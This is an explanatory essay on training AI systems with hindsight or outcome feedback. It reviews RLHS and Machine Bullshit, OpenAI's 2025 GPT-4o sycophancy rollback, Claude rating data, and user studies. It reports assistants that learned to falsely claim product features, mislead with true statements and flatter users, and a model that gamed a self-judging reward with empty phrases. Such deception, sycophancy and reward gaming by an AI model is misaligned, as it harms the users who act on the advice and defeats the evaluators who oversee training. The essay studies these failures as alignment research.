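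The margin covers only the future the evaluator has not seen. It has no term for errors in what she has been shown, so fifty steps of a badly mistaken simulation would satisfy it as well as fifty accurate ones. The researchers stress that their result holds even when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. The protection against manipulation does hold in that case, but the theorem does not ensure that the simulated outcomes are accurate.

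### Training an assistant to give shopping advice

The researchers built three tasks in which an AI assistant helps a customer shop for a product, choose a restaurant or choose an online course. A program invents the options. For a television, it picks a price and fills in a table that marks each of eight features as present, absent or unspecified. Restaurant features include fresh pasta, and course features include mentoring. The assistant can read the table, but the customer sees only the three options, sometimes with prices, and has to ask about the rest.

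The models being trained were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who talked with the assistants of two shops, chose an item or left without one, and then said which shop gave better service. Each small model learned from 10,000 such comparisons.

For some policies, the simulated customer compared the shops right after the conversations. For others, it first received information about the outcome. Under partial hindsight this information was limited and did not cover all the other items, while under "oracle" hindsight the customer learned everything. The researchers then scored each test purchase:

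- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the item lacked the required feature
- 1 if the item had the feature and the customer had no price requirement
- the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, if price mattered

In one of their scenarios, the customer needs an 8K television and wants the cheapest one that qualifies.

| Choice | Price | Resolution in the hidden table | Score |
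|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,860 | 8K | 1,438 ÷ 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Option B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| Option C | $1,438 | 8K | 1,438 ÷ 1,438 = 1 |
| No purchase | – | – | 0 |

The −1 depends on counting an unspecified feature as missing. An assistant trained on immediate feedback told the customer that option B had 8K and was the cheapest, and the customer bought it. An assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended option C. Anyone judging from the conversations alone would probably prefer the false advice, because option B seems to offer the same resolution as option C for $428 less.

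The results below are for the Llama-2-7B assistants on the full test set. The researchers used both DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training against a reward model. The satisfaction scale runs from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Rating, PPO | Utility, PPO | Rating, DPO | Utility, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
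| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. Leaving without buying always scores 0, so they would have done better to ignore the assistant and leave. The assistants trained with hindsight scored slightly above 0, on a scale that goes up to 1.

The researchers also report substantial improvements in the restaurant and course tasks. After fine-tuning, they tested Llama-3-8B on unrelated questions. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up answers, the original model scored 0.57. Training on immediate feedback lowered this to 0.50, while training with hindsight left it almost unchanged at 0.58. On a second set of hallucination tests, training with hindsight raised the average from 0.44 to 0.50.

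Even with partial hindsight, a customer may not discover what an assistant left out. In one failure the researchers describe, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two qualified, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one and called it the only match. The customer bought it, which resulted in a score of 0.81. She could learn that her dishwasher had the right racks without finding out about the cheaper one. The researchers accept that this feedback might still encourage an assistant to hide prices or deceive customers about them, which is another instance of the partial observation problem.

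### What the assistants learned to say

The same group then looked more closely at the assistants trained on immediate feedback in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The researchers changed the hidden table's entry for the cheapest item in each of the 1,200 test scenarios and recorded how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the item had the feature the customer wanted.

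| Feature in the hidden table | Claimed as present, before training | Claimed as present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the assistant had lost track of the facts, they also asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is

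$$BI = 1 - |r|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is near 0 when claims closely follow beliefs, or consistently reverse them, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 with training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the truth so much as "uncommitted to reporting it".

Some of the misleading advice was paltering, which means using only true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Before training, paltering was associated with a 0.49 drop in the customer's utility, holding other kinds of misleading language constant. After training, the drop was 0.89, the largest among the four kinds measured. A fact-checker who marks only false sentences would approve such an answer, but an evaluator who learns that the customer bought the wrong item has a reason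 to mark it down.

By the researchers' measure, paltering increased by 57.8% in the shopping task but by only about 7.9% across 2,400 scenarios in which the assistant played other roles, such as financial adviser. An AI judge counted the instances. It agreed fairly well with the majority of human readers, although those readers often disagreed with one another about what qualified.

*Machine Bullshit* reuses the models and shopping data from the earlier project, so it extends that work rather than replicating it. Neither seems to have been independently replicated yet.

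### Two hundred people in an imaginary shop

To test whether hindsight training helps real people, *RLHS* recruited 200 participants in the United States through Prolific, a website for online studies. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten participants consulted a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate feedback, and ten consulted one trained with partial hindsight.

The researchers gave each participant a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants could ask about the feature or the price, and they received replies the assistant had generated in advance. They then bought an item or nothing. After rating the service from 1 to 5, buyers learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers decided whether to keep the item or return it. The regret rate measures how often buyers returned the item.

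| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback ("RLHF") | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they learned the outcome, participants rated the two assistants almost equally, with the worse one slightly ahead (first row). A developer who relied on ratings collected at the end of a chat would therefore have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. The first rating did not correlate significantly with utility for the assistant trained on immediate feedback, but it did for the other assistant.

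The difference in utility is highly significant (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸), but that p-value is roughly what a test would give if it treated the 100 people in each group as independent. The ten people who consulted the same assistant in the same scenario chose from the same prepared replies, so the study covers only ten sets of replies from each assistant. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the difference, since the assistants' hallucination rate over those scenarios fell from 80% to 0%. It is harder to say how far the result extends to other products or longer conversations.

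### What was real in these experiments

| | Main training runs | Study with 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| Who consulted the assistant and chose | Llama-3.1-70B | People |
| Where the requirement came from | The researchers | The researchers |
| What the evaluator learned afterwards | A simulated outcome | Whether the item met the requirement |
| Who judged the service | Llama-3.1-70B | The same people |
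| Did the judgments train a model? | Yes | No |

None of the assistants that the researchers compared were trained on human judgments. Both papers use "RLHF" to mean training on immediate feedback, which Llama-3.1-70B supplied in these runs. The large drop in utility therefore shows what happens when an AI evaluator judges without knowing the outcome. The study with people makes it plausible that human evaluators would cause a similar drop, because participants' first ratings did not favor the better assistant either.

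The researchers also directly compared the simulated customer's choices with people's. Thirty people judged each of ten training scenarios, and the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten. Its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging, but it would not be surprising even if the true match rate were only 80%, and a majority vote doesn't show how much the thirty people disagreed.

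In the January 2025 version, the researchers wrote that after a purchase "the system provides ground truth information about the outcome", whereas in the later version a world model simulates the outcome. Both descriptions fit a shop where a table already records what each item has, and "ground truth" here means what the table contains.

Of the four meanings of ground truth, these experiments cover fact and specification. The table shows whether option B has 8K, if it lists a resolution, and the scoring rule is a stated check. The rule treats a wasted $1,010 the same as a wasted $1,860, and gives a suitable item a positive score no matter how overpriced it is. In training, every consequence was simulated. The 200 participants made real choices in response to the advice, but none of them paid for a television, waited for it to arrive or watched it. Their own interests were hardly involved,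 because the researchers had told them what to want. When participants returned the imaginary television after five minutes, they were mostly reporting that they had failed the task.

In the shop, the evaluator could have had the decisive information before the purchase. Likewise, the rater in the lease example could be told about the amendment on the last page without waiting for the landlord to act. So the experiments don't separate the benefit of seeing consequences from the benefit of having the facts. A developer could separate them by giving some evaluators the feature table during the conversation and others only the outcome. Outcomes might still add something, as they would for paltering, and judging by them would also avoid penalizing an assistant whose error didn't change the customer's choice.

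### When the simulator shares the assistant's mistake

If a developer applies the method to the tenant's case, a language model has to predict what landlords will do, because no table records it. The label still depends on a forecast, now made by the model instead of the evaluator.

The researchers argue that an inaccurate world model is tolerable because its errors do not depend on the output, so the assistant has no incentive to manipulate them. To test a weaker simulator, they replaced Llama-3.1-70B with the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B. Under PPO, average utility was 0.12 with the smaller simulator, 0.18 with the larger one, and −0.71 with immediate feedback. The smaller simulator kept most of the benefit, but the test used a shop where the features were already on record.

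An assistant can benefit from a simulator's errors without manipulating anyone, because its advice influences which action the user takes. If the simulator overestimates how often landlords return deposits by as much as the raters in the earlier example did, the assistant will learn to recommend moving out without a written agreement. Even if it gives this advice in plain and modest language, the tenant will be worse off on average.

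The assistant and the simulator are especially likely to share the same mistaken belief if they are the same model or learned from similar text. An evaluator who reads that the landlord paid cannot detect the error from a single simulated result. She may be more confident in her label than raters who know they are guessing.

Keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt is also harder when the advice is more than a choice between three items. If the assistant drafts a tenant's letter, the prompt must include the letter so that the simulator can predict the landlord's reply. The assistant could then earn reward for a phrase that improves the simulated reply but would not sway a real landlord. Evaluators still read the conversation before judging, so a pleasant tone may affect their labels even when the outcome is fixed.

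The method can still be an improvement without a table. A capable model may predict how often landlords pay more accurately than a rater would, and the assistant's reassurances can't affect that prediction if they aren't in the model's input. The researchers expect their method to work better as world models become more accurate, even if those models aren't aligned with human values. A developer would first need evidence that the simulator predicts this kind of event well.

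### Testing simulated people against real ones

*TellOnce* (2026) gives some idea of how closely models can imitate users. It simulates the corrections that people give to coding agents. In a test on 357 real corrections from five AI researchers, the simulator recovered the preference behind the correction about two thirds of the time, so a simulated user of this quality would often object for the wrong reason.

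*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a test on 4,000 real conversations with varied user reactions. One score compares the simulated users' text with the real users' text on several measures. If real users complained in 20% of conversations and simulated users in 15%, for example, a measure of complaints would contribute $1 - |0.15/0.20 - 1|$, or 0.75. Because the score compares totals, it can be high even if the simulated users complain in the wrong conversations.

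Playing someone who is mistaken may be harder still. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) asked language models to act as students with a particular misconception. The models could produce reasoning that fit the misconception, but after receiving feedback they dropped the misconception and solved the problem again. It made almost no difference whether the feedback addressed the misconception. A model playing a tenant who misunderstands her lease might similarly recover from bad advice that would mislead a real tenant, so the simulated consequences would look too mild. This was less of a danger in the shop, because a model couldn't work out the features of an invented television from what it knew about real ones.

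Using several simulators could reduce the influence of one model's errors. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) runs simulated conversations on several underlying models and has judges compare each with what the real user did. It also uses the term "hindsight feedback", but for what these comparisons reveal about its description of the user. The judges need a real conversation to compare against, and a chat about a lease usually ends before the landlord does anything. Several models could also agree because they all learned the same false belief.

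*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) reports that a model trained on simulated interviews kept its advantage when an evaluator from another model family scored it. The researchers still conclude that simulated evaluation can rank models but cannot determine how much better one is, or in which cases. A developer of the tenant's assistant might therefore learn which of two versions is better overall, but not which tenants it would harm.

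*RLHS* describes two limits of its method that apply here. Asking a simulator a simple question may miss the causes in a process with many stages, so the paper suggests simulations that change as the user and her circumstances do. It also notes that people can value the same outcome differently, and proposes adding a model of each user's preferences. For a tenant who would gladly give up her deposit to leave a damp apartment, the simulator would have to predict how she will feel about the move as well as what the landlord will do.

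## What users know that hired raters do not

The tenant who asked about her lease knows things that a rater can't see on a screen. She knows that the apartment is damp, that the landlord took four months to fix the boiler, and that she couldn't afford a court case over the deposit. She also knows what she meant by her question. If she follows the assistant's advice, she will also find out how the landlord responds.

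But developers often collect feedback before users have acted on an output or checked its claims, as Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues point out in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026). An early thumbs-up from the tenant is still foresight feedback, though she knows more about her own life than a rater does, and probably less about housing law.

### What a user could ever find out

Economists sort goods in a way that also works for AI answers. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge before paying, such as the style of a dress, from experience qualities, which she discovers only by using the product, such as the taste of canned tuna. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after normal use, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). For example, a patient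 whose surgeon has removed her appendix feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased.

One answer can have qualities of all three kinds:

| Request | What the user can judge on reading (search) | What she can learn by acting on it (experience) | What she may never learn (credence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendlier letter to the landlord | Whether the tone suits her | How the landlord replies | Whether a firmer letter would have got her more money |
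| A dinner recipe for four | Whether she has the ingredients | Whether it tastes good and feeds four | Whether it affected her health years later |
| A program that sorts her expenses | Whether the instructions are clear | Whether it runs on her files | Whether it has a security flaw that nobody has used |
| Advice on leaving the apartment early | Whether it answers her question | Whether the deposit comes back | Whether she gave up a legal claim she had never heard of |

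Whether someone can judge a quality of an AI answer on reading it, only after acting on it, or never depends partly on who they are. A housing lawyer could check the legal advice by reading it, while the tenant might discover an error only when the landlord refuses to pay. If the landlord pays anyway, the tenant may never discover it.

A user who rates a response at the end of a chat can judge some qualities by reading it but has to guess at the rest. If the developer asks her again later, her rating can also reflect what she learned by acting on the response. Waiting doesn't help with credence qualities, which she can't judge even then. Darby and Karni studied how sellers respond to this. A repair shop that both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair can charge for work the car didn't need, because the car runs well either way. Similarly, training on users' ratings doesn't penalize defects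 that users never discover, however late they rate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of training on users' ratings went wrong. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to please the user. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

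The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, more recent data and an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users gave in ChatGPT. OpenAI already used several reward signals in reinforcement learning, including whether a response was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift.

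An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 10%, the honest answer leads by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. At 30%, it trails by 0.2, because 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Training now favors flattery, though only the weights have changed. OpenAI did not give the real weights. It also did not describe a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so its account of the signal's role is its best judgment, not a measurement.

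Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. The company released the update based on the users' reactions and later said this was the wrong decision.

The trial was unlikely to catch the problem. In trials of this kind, OpenAI tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers users choose, and patterns of use. If training has taught a model to earn thumbs-up, a trial that counts thumbs-up will tend to show that the training succeeded. There were fewer expert testers, but they were judging something other than what the trial measured.

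By Sunday, April 27, after two days of monitoring, the problem was clear to OpenAI. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model. The signals it monitored included user feedback, so users also helped to reveal the fault. OpenAI does not specify which kind of feedback helped. Written complaints are a plausible guess, since a user can object in writing to flattery that she would have given a thumbs-up when she first saw it.

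The Wall Street Journal later reported that, besides thumbs ratings, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. According to extracts from the article that ziyunli posted in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, early versions trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using these choices for later updates because users liked the results, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

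Users' enthusiasm was an early sign of trouble. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that in March 2025 OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. Those emails would have counted as strong approval if they had been ratings.

By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, users and their families were giving sharply different accounts of its effects. Mint's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* quotes a man who says that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. The same article reports that a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone.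 The lawsuits are allegations, and a court would have to decide what caused each event. Even ratings collected later can miss the worst outcomes, because the users who suffer them may not be alive to give a rating.

### Whether OpenAI has explained how it measures long-term usefulness

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". By August, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), its aim had become to better measure "real-world usefulness over the long term". Satisfaction is the user's opinion and could stay high for years after bad advice, whereas usefulness depends on what the advice did for them.

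Neither post explains whom OpenAI would ask, how long it would wait, what would count as useful, or whether the results would become a reward in training. OpenAI did say in August that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it treats a return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But the tenant might come back because the advice worked, or because the landlord has kept the deposit and she now needs help with a court claim.

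The closest thing to a stated method covers only education. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes measurements developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a research group at Stanford. Automatic classifiers find moments in a conversation when a student is learning something, and AI graders score whether she reached her goal. Other graders follow the same student's conversations over time. Students also take standardized tests of memory, creativity and critical thinking, and schools can add exam scores or classroom observations if they have them.

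Most of these components analyze the chat, so they can detect that a student seemed to understand, but it takes the tests and exam scores to show whether she could solve the problem alone the next week. OpenAI had already used exams in a trial with more than 300 college students, some of whom had access to a "study mode" that guides students instead of giving them the answer. In microeconomics, those with access scored roughly 15% higher than students who used ordinary online resources without AI. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A larger study in Estonia covers nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18.

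OpenAI writes that it wants a mechanism for improving models based on these outcomes, but does not report having trained a model on them. Outcomes are also unusually easy to measure in education because schools already test their students, whereas nobody routinely follows up with tenants to find out how their moves went.

For personal advice, OpenAI worked with 170 mental-health professionals in 2025 and more recently consulted over 80 licensed experts, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. They helped shape a test of whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognizes urgency and encourages people to seek human help. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds from its predecessor's level. This is probably real progress, and outside researchers found improvements too. Of the four meanings, though, what the experts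 wrote fits "specification". A model can pass the test without anyone learning how the users fared, and none of these publications contains a general method for finding that out.

### Half a million rated conversations

OpenAI's posts describe a single update, whereas Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 read each conversation that passed a first screening and assessed whether it could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

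The researchers also used the model to find signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user writing that Claude had opened her eyes to a conspiracy, or that she regretted sending a message it had drafted. They then compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share across all rated conversations.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up compared with the average |
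|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgment at odds with her values | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had acted against her values | Much lower |

In both the second row and the last, some people had already acted and met with consequences. Those with false beliefs had canceled subscriptions, confronted supposed conspirators and ended relationships, and some had lost money or damaged their health. Most of them still held the belief. By contrast, those who had sent Claude's messages to a partner or relative often regretted it at once, because they could see from the reply, or the lack of one, that something was wrong.

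A user can experience the consequences of an answer without her rating reflecting them. She has to notice what happened and connect it with the answer, and a false belief can prevent that. Suppose an assistant overlooks an amendment to a tenant's lease and tells her that clause 14 protects her deposit, and she gives the answer a thumbs-up. When the landlord refuses to return the deposit, she may conclude that he is a cheat. If the assistant then sympathizes with her, she has a reason to give it a second thumbs-up.

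The low ratings in the last two rows are weaker evidence than they seem. Expressions of regret were among the signs the classifier looked for, so it was bound to find unhappy users and miss those who didn't express their regret. The thumbs ratings also apply to whole conversations, so we can't tell which reply the user was rating or whether she had seen the consequence when she gave the rating.

Other limits affect every row. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The researchers also could not know how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Confirmed cases were rare. In the separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations, the classifier found signs of an adopted false belief in about one in 2,000 and of a distorted action in about one in 5,500. It found no distorted value judgments in that sample, so the third row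 may rest on few conversations.

A developer does not have to train directly on users' ratings, and Sharma and colleagues checked what one of Anthropic's reward models would favor. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit responses that take over a user's judgment, generated 32 responses to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from larger and larger groups. The share of picked responses that took over the user's judgment hardly changed as the groups grew. The reward model, which was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not show the strong preference for these responses that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it did not discourage them either.

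### Follow-up messages

A user's next message can carry more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If a program crashes and she pastes the error message into the chat, the AI's developer has a record of a real consequence within minutes. The regretful messages in the Claude data also record real consequences, as would a tenant's message three months later saying "he kept the deposit". A developer could have an AI model search conversations for such reports and turn them into labels. Each label would then give hindsight feedback on a real outcome, rather than a simulated one as in *RLHS*.

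The label would still depend on the user's account. "Thanks, that worked" might mean that the landlord has paid, or only that the letter has the right tone. People who hit a problem also have more reason to return than people whose problem is solved, so silence is hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so if a tenant opened a new chat to complain about the landlord, they would not have connected her complaint to the advice she had followed. They recommend that future studies follow users across several conversations and interview them.

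Follow-up messages work best for qualities that users discover soon after trying an output, such as whether code runs. Outcomes in everyday life take longer to appear, and most people have no reason to report them to a chatbot.

### Asking users a second time

Developers can ask users for reports instead of waiting for them. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension for this called BITE. When someone talks to a chatbot about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, a pop-up asks them to rate the answer. If they later open an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, the extension shows them the old exchange and asks whether they would now rate it differently. For example, an airline's booking confirmation might trigger the question after a chat about flights.

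Eight people, most of them students, used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of these received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Many second ratings differed from the first:

| Rating | Number that changed | Went up | Went down | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
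| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

On every measure, most changes were unfavorable to the chatbot. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant by the usual threshold, and it would not be significant after correcting for testing five ratings at once. The 29 lower ratings may have come from just four participants, because the p-value for clarity is the one a standard test gives when it compares people's averages and only four people changed, all in the same direction.

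The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and told colleagues about it with complete confidence, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it. Another followed a recipe that had looked fine, but needed YouTube to understand it and ended up with less food than expected, though this was not one of the rated conversations. A third read several papers after a chat about a school project, then raised the chat's scores for relevance and accuracy.

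Only the recipe involved a consequence of following the advice. The colleague and the papers supplied facts that a rater with enough time could have looked up on the first day. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also say that the email is only an occasion to ask, and does not show that the user acted on the answer or that the answer caused anything. About 69% of the recorded activity concerned homework, for which two days may be long enough, but for the tenant two days would be about three months too early.

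Repeated surveys may also have changed how people judged. One participant said the surveys had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed her. Without a group that received the second question at random times, nobody can separate the effect of new information from the effect of judging a second time.

### Advice that people followed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a much larger study with 2,302 people who were representative of the UK population (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to report what they had done and how they felt.

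In the groups that discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, where the chatbot had also made suggestions. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. Many would therefore probably act on bad advice if they received it. A filter removed potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them, and the researchers estimate that without it about 1% of participants would have received at least one.

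Discussing a problem produced no lasting gain in well-being over discussing a hobby. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group immediately after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. About 6% to 8% of participants showed worsening symptoms of anxiety or depression, at similar rates in every group.

The participants' own verdicts would have given a different impression. When Luettgau and colleagues asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better, those who had followed it scored about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. The gap was just as large when the advice was about hobbies as when it was about personal problems. Perhaps acting on any suggestion lifts people's mood, or perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better. A developer who asked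 only people with personal problems would have missed the comparison with hobbies and could have taken their answers as proof that the advice worked.

The trial's participants reported their own behavior, and some may have claimed to follow advice because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The comparison group also had a friendly conversation, so the trial does not show that the advice was worse than none. Twenty minutes with a chatbot is a small part of a person's month, and a broad questionnaire about well-being could miss a real improvement in one area of life. For example, if the tenant got her deposit back but had a bad winter for other reasons, her score would fall.

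The same difficulty appears in a survey Anthropic ran in 2026. According to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026), the company questioned 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. How much people used Claude had almost no relationship with their well-being. Those who felt in control of their use tended to report better lives, but Anthropic could not tell which caused which. Questions like these reflect a user's interests better than a thumbs-up does. But when the survey recorded a fall of 0.09 points in people's sense of their own capabilities, a developer could not trace it to any particular answer from Claude, because the survey covered six months and hundreds of possible influences.

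### When experience itself misleads

Users may also misjudge an effect while they are experiencing it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how flattery affects people in a dispute. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, even when the user described deceiving or harming someone. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either tended to take their side or did not.

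After talking to the flattering model, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Ratings would therefore have favored the flattering model. The researchers measured intentions and did not follow participants to see whether any friendships ended.

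A later rating might not correct this, because the advice also affects what the user observes. Someone who apologizes finds out how the friend responds, but someone who doesn't may never learn that the friend was ready to make up, and may take the continuing silence as confirmation that the friend was at fault. The flattery has then made the quality of the advice something the user can't judge even after following it, which economists call a credence quality rather than an experience quality.

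People can misjudge even time, which is easier to score than personal conflicts. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). For each of 246 tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools.

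The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. As experts judging their own finished work, they were better placed to evaluate the tools than most users, but they would still have rewarded them for saving time. A programmer does each task only once, with or without AI, so she has to guess how long it would have taken the other way.

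The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. METR began a second study with newer tools in August 2025, and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial now seemed to finish tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld the tasks they expected it to help with most. Their reluctance also made it harder to compare work with and without AI, which is how the first trial had exposed programmers' mistaken estimates.

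## Rewards computed from recorded events

METR could detect the programmers' mistake only because it had a record of how long each task took. A developer can also use records in training, by basing the reward on a recorded event instead of anyone's opinion of the output. Someone or something still has to decide whether the event occurred, and the event may have little to do with how the user fared.

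| Source of the reward | Event | Resolver | Delay | Meaning of ground truth it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The final answer matches the key | A program that compares the two | Seconds | Fact, if the key is right |
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof is valid | The checking program | Usually seconds or minutes | Fact, about the formal statement |
| Unit tests | The code returns the expected results | The program that runs the tests | Seconds or minutes | Specification |
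| Forecasting question | Something happens by a set date, or doesn't | A language model, a data feed or a betting market | A day to several weeks | Fact, about the future |
| Advertisement | A reader clicks | The platform's log | Soon after the reader sees it | An early consequence for the advertiser |
| Code suggestion | The user accepts it | The code editor | Seconds | None: the user has only begun to act |
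| Code edit | The edit is still there later | The code editor | Up to about an hour | An early consequence for the user |

### Answer keys and proof checkers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model using automatic checks. In mathematics, the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program compares the answer with a key. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer earns the full reward.

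Most answer keys contain whole numbers or short expressions. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls data "unverifiable" when no reasonably simple automatic procedure can check the answer. It gives long mathematical proofs as an example, because judging one takes an expert. This is true of proofs in ordinary prose, but if the model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the rules. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the person asked, since a valid proof of the wrong statement also passes.

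*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) compared two rewards for training a small model on grade-school mathematics. One was based on an answer key. The other increased with the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when shown its own solution and asked "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% with either reward.

The researchers then trained the second version for much longer. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy collapsed, because it had learned to write solutions that got a "Yes" whether or not they were right. Some contained empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging four models' judgments did not prevent the collapse, but showing the evaluator the true answer to 1% of the problems largely did. A developer with only a few reliable answer keys may therefore still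 benefit from them.

### What a passed test establishes

A passed unit test covers only one input. Suppose a program calculates how much of a deposit a landlord owes, and a test checks that a $1,000 deposit with $200 of damage gives $800. A program that subtracts the damage passes, but so does one that always returns 800. A second test with other numbers would catch the second program. Neither test covers damage that exceeds the deposit, where subtraction would return a negative amount.

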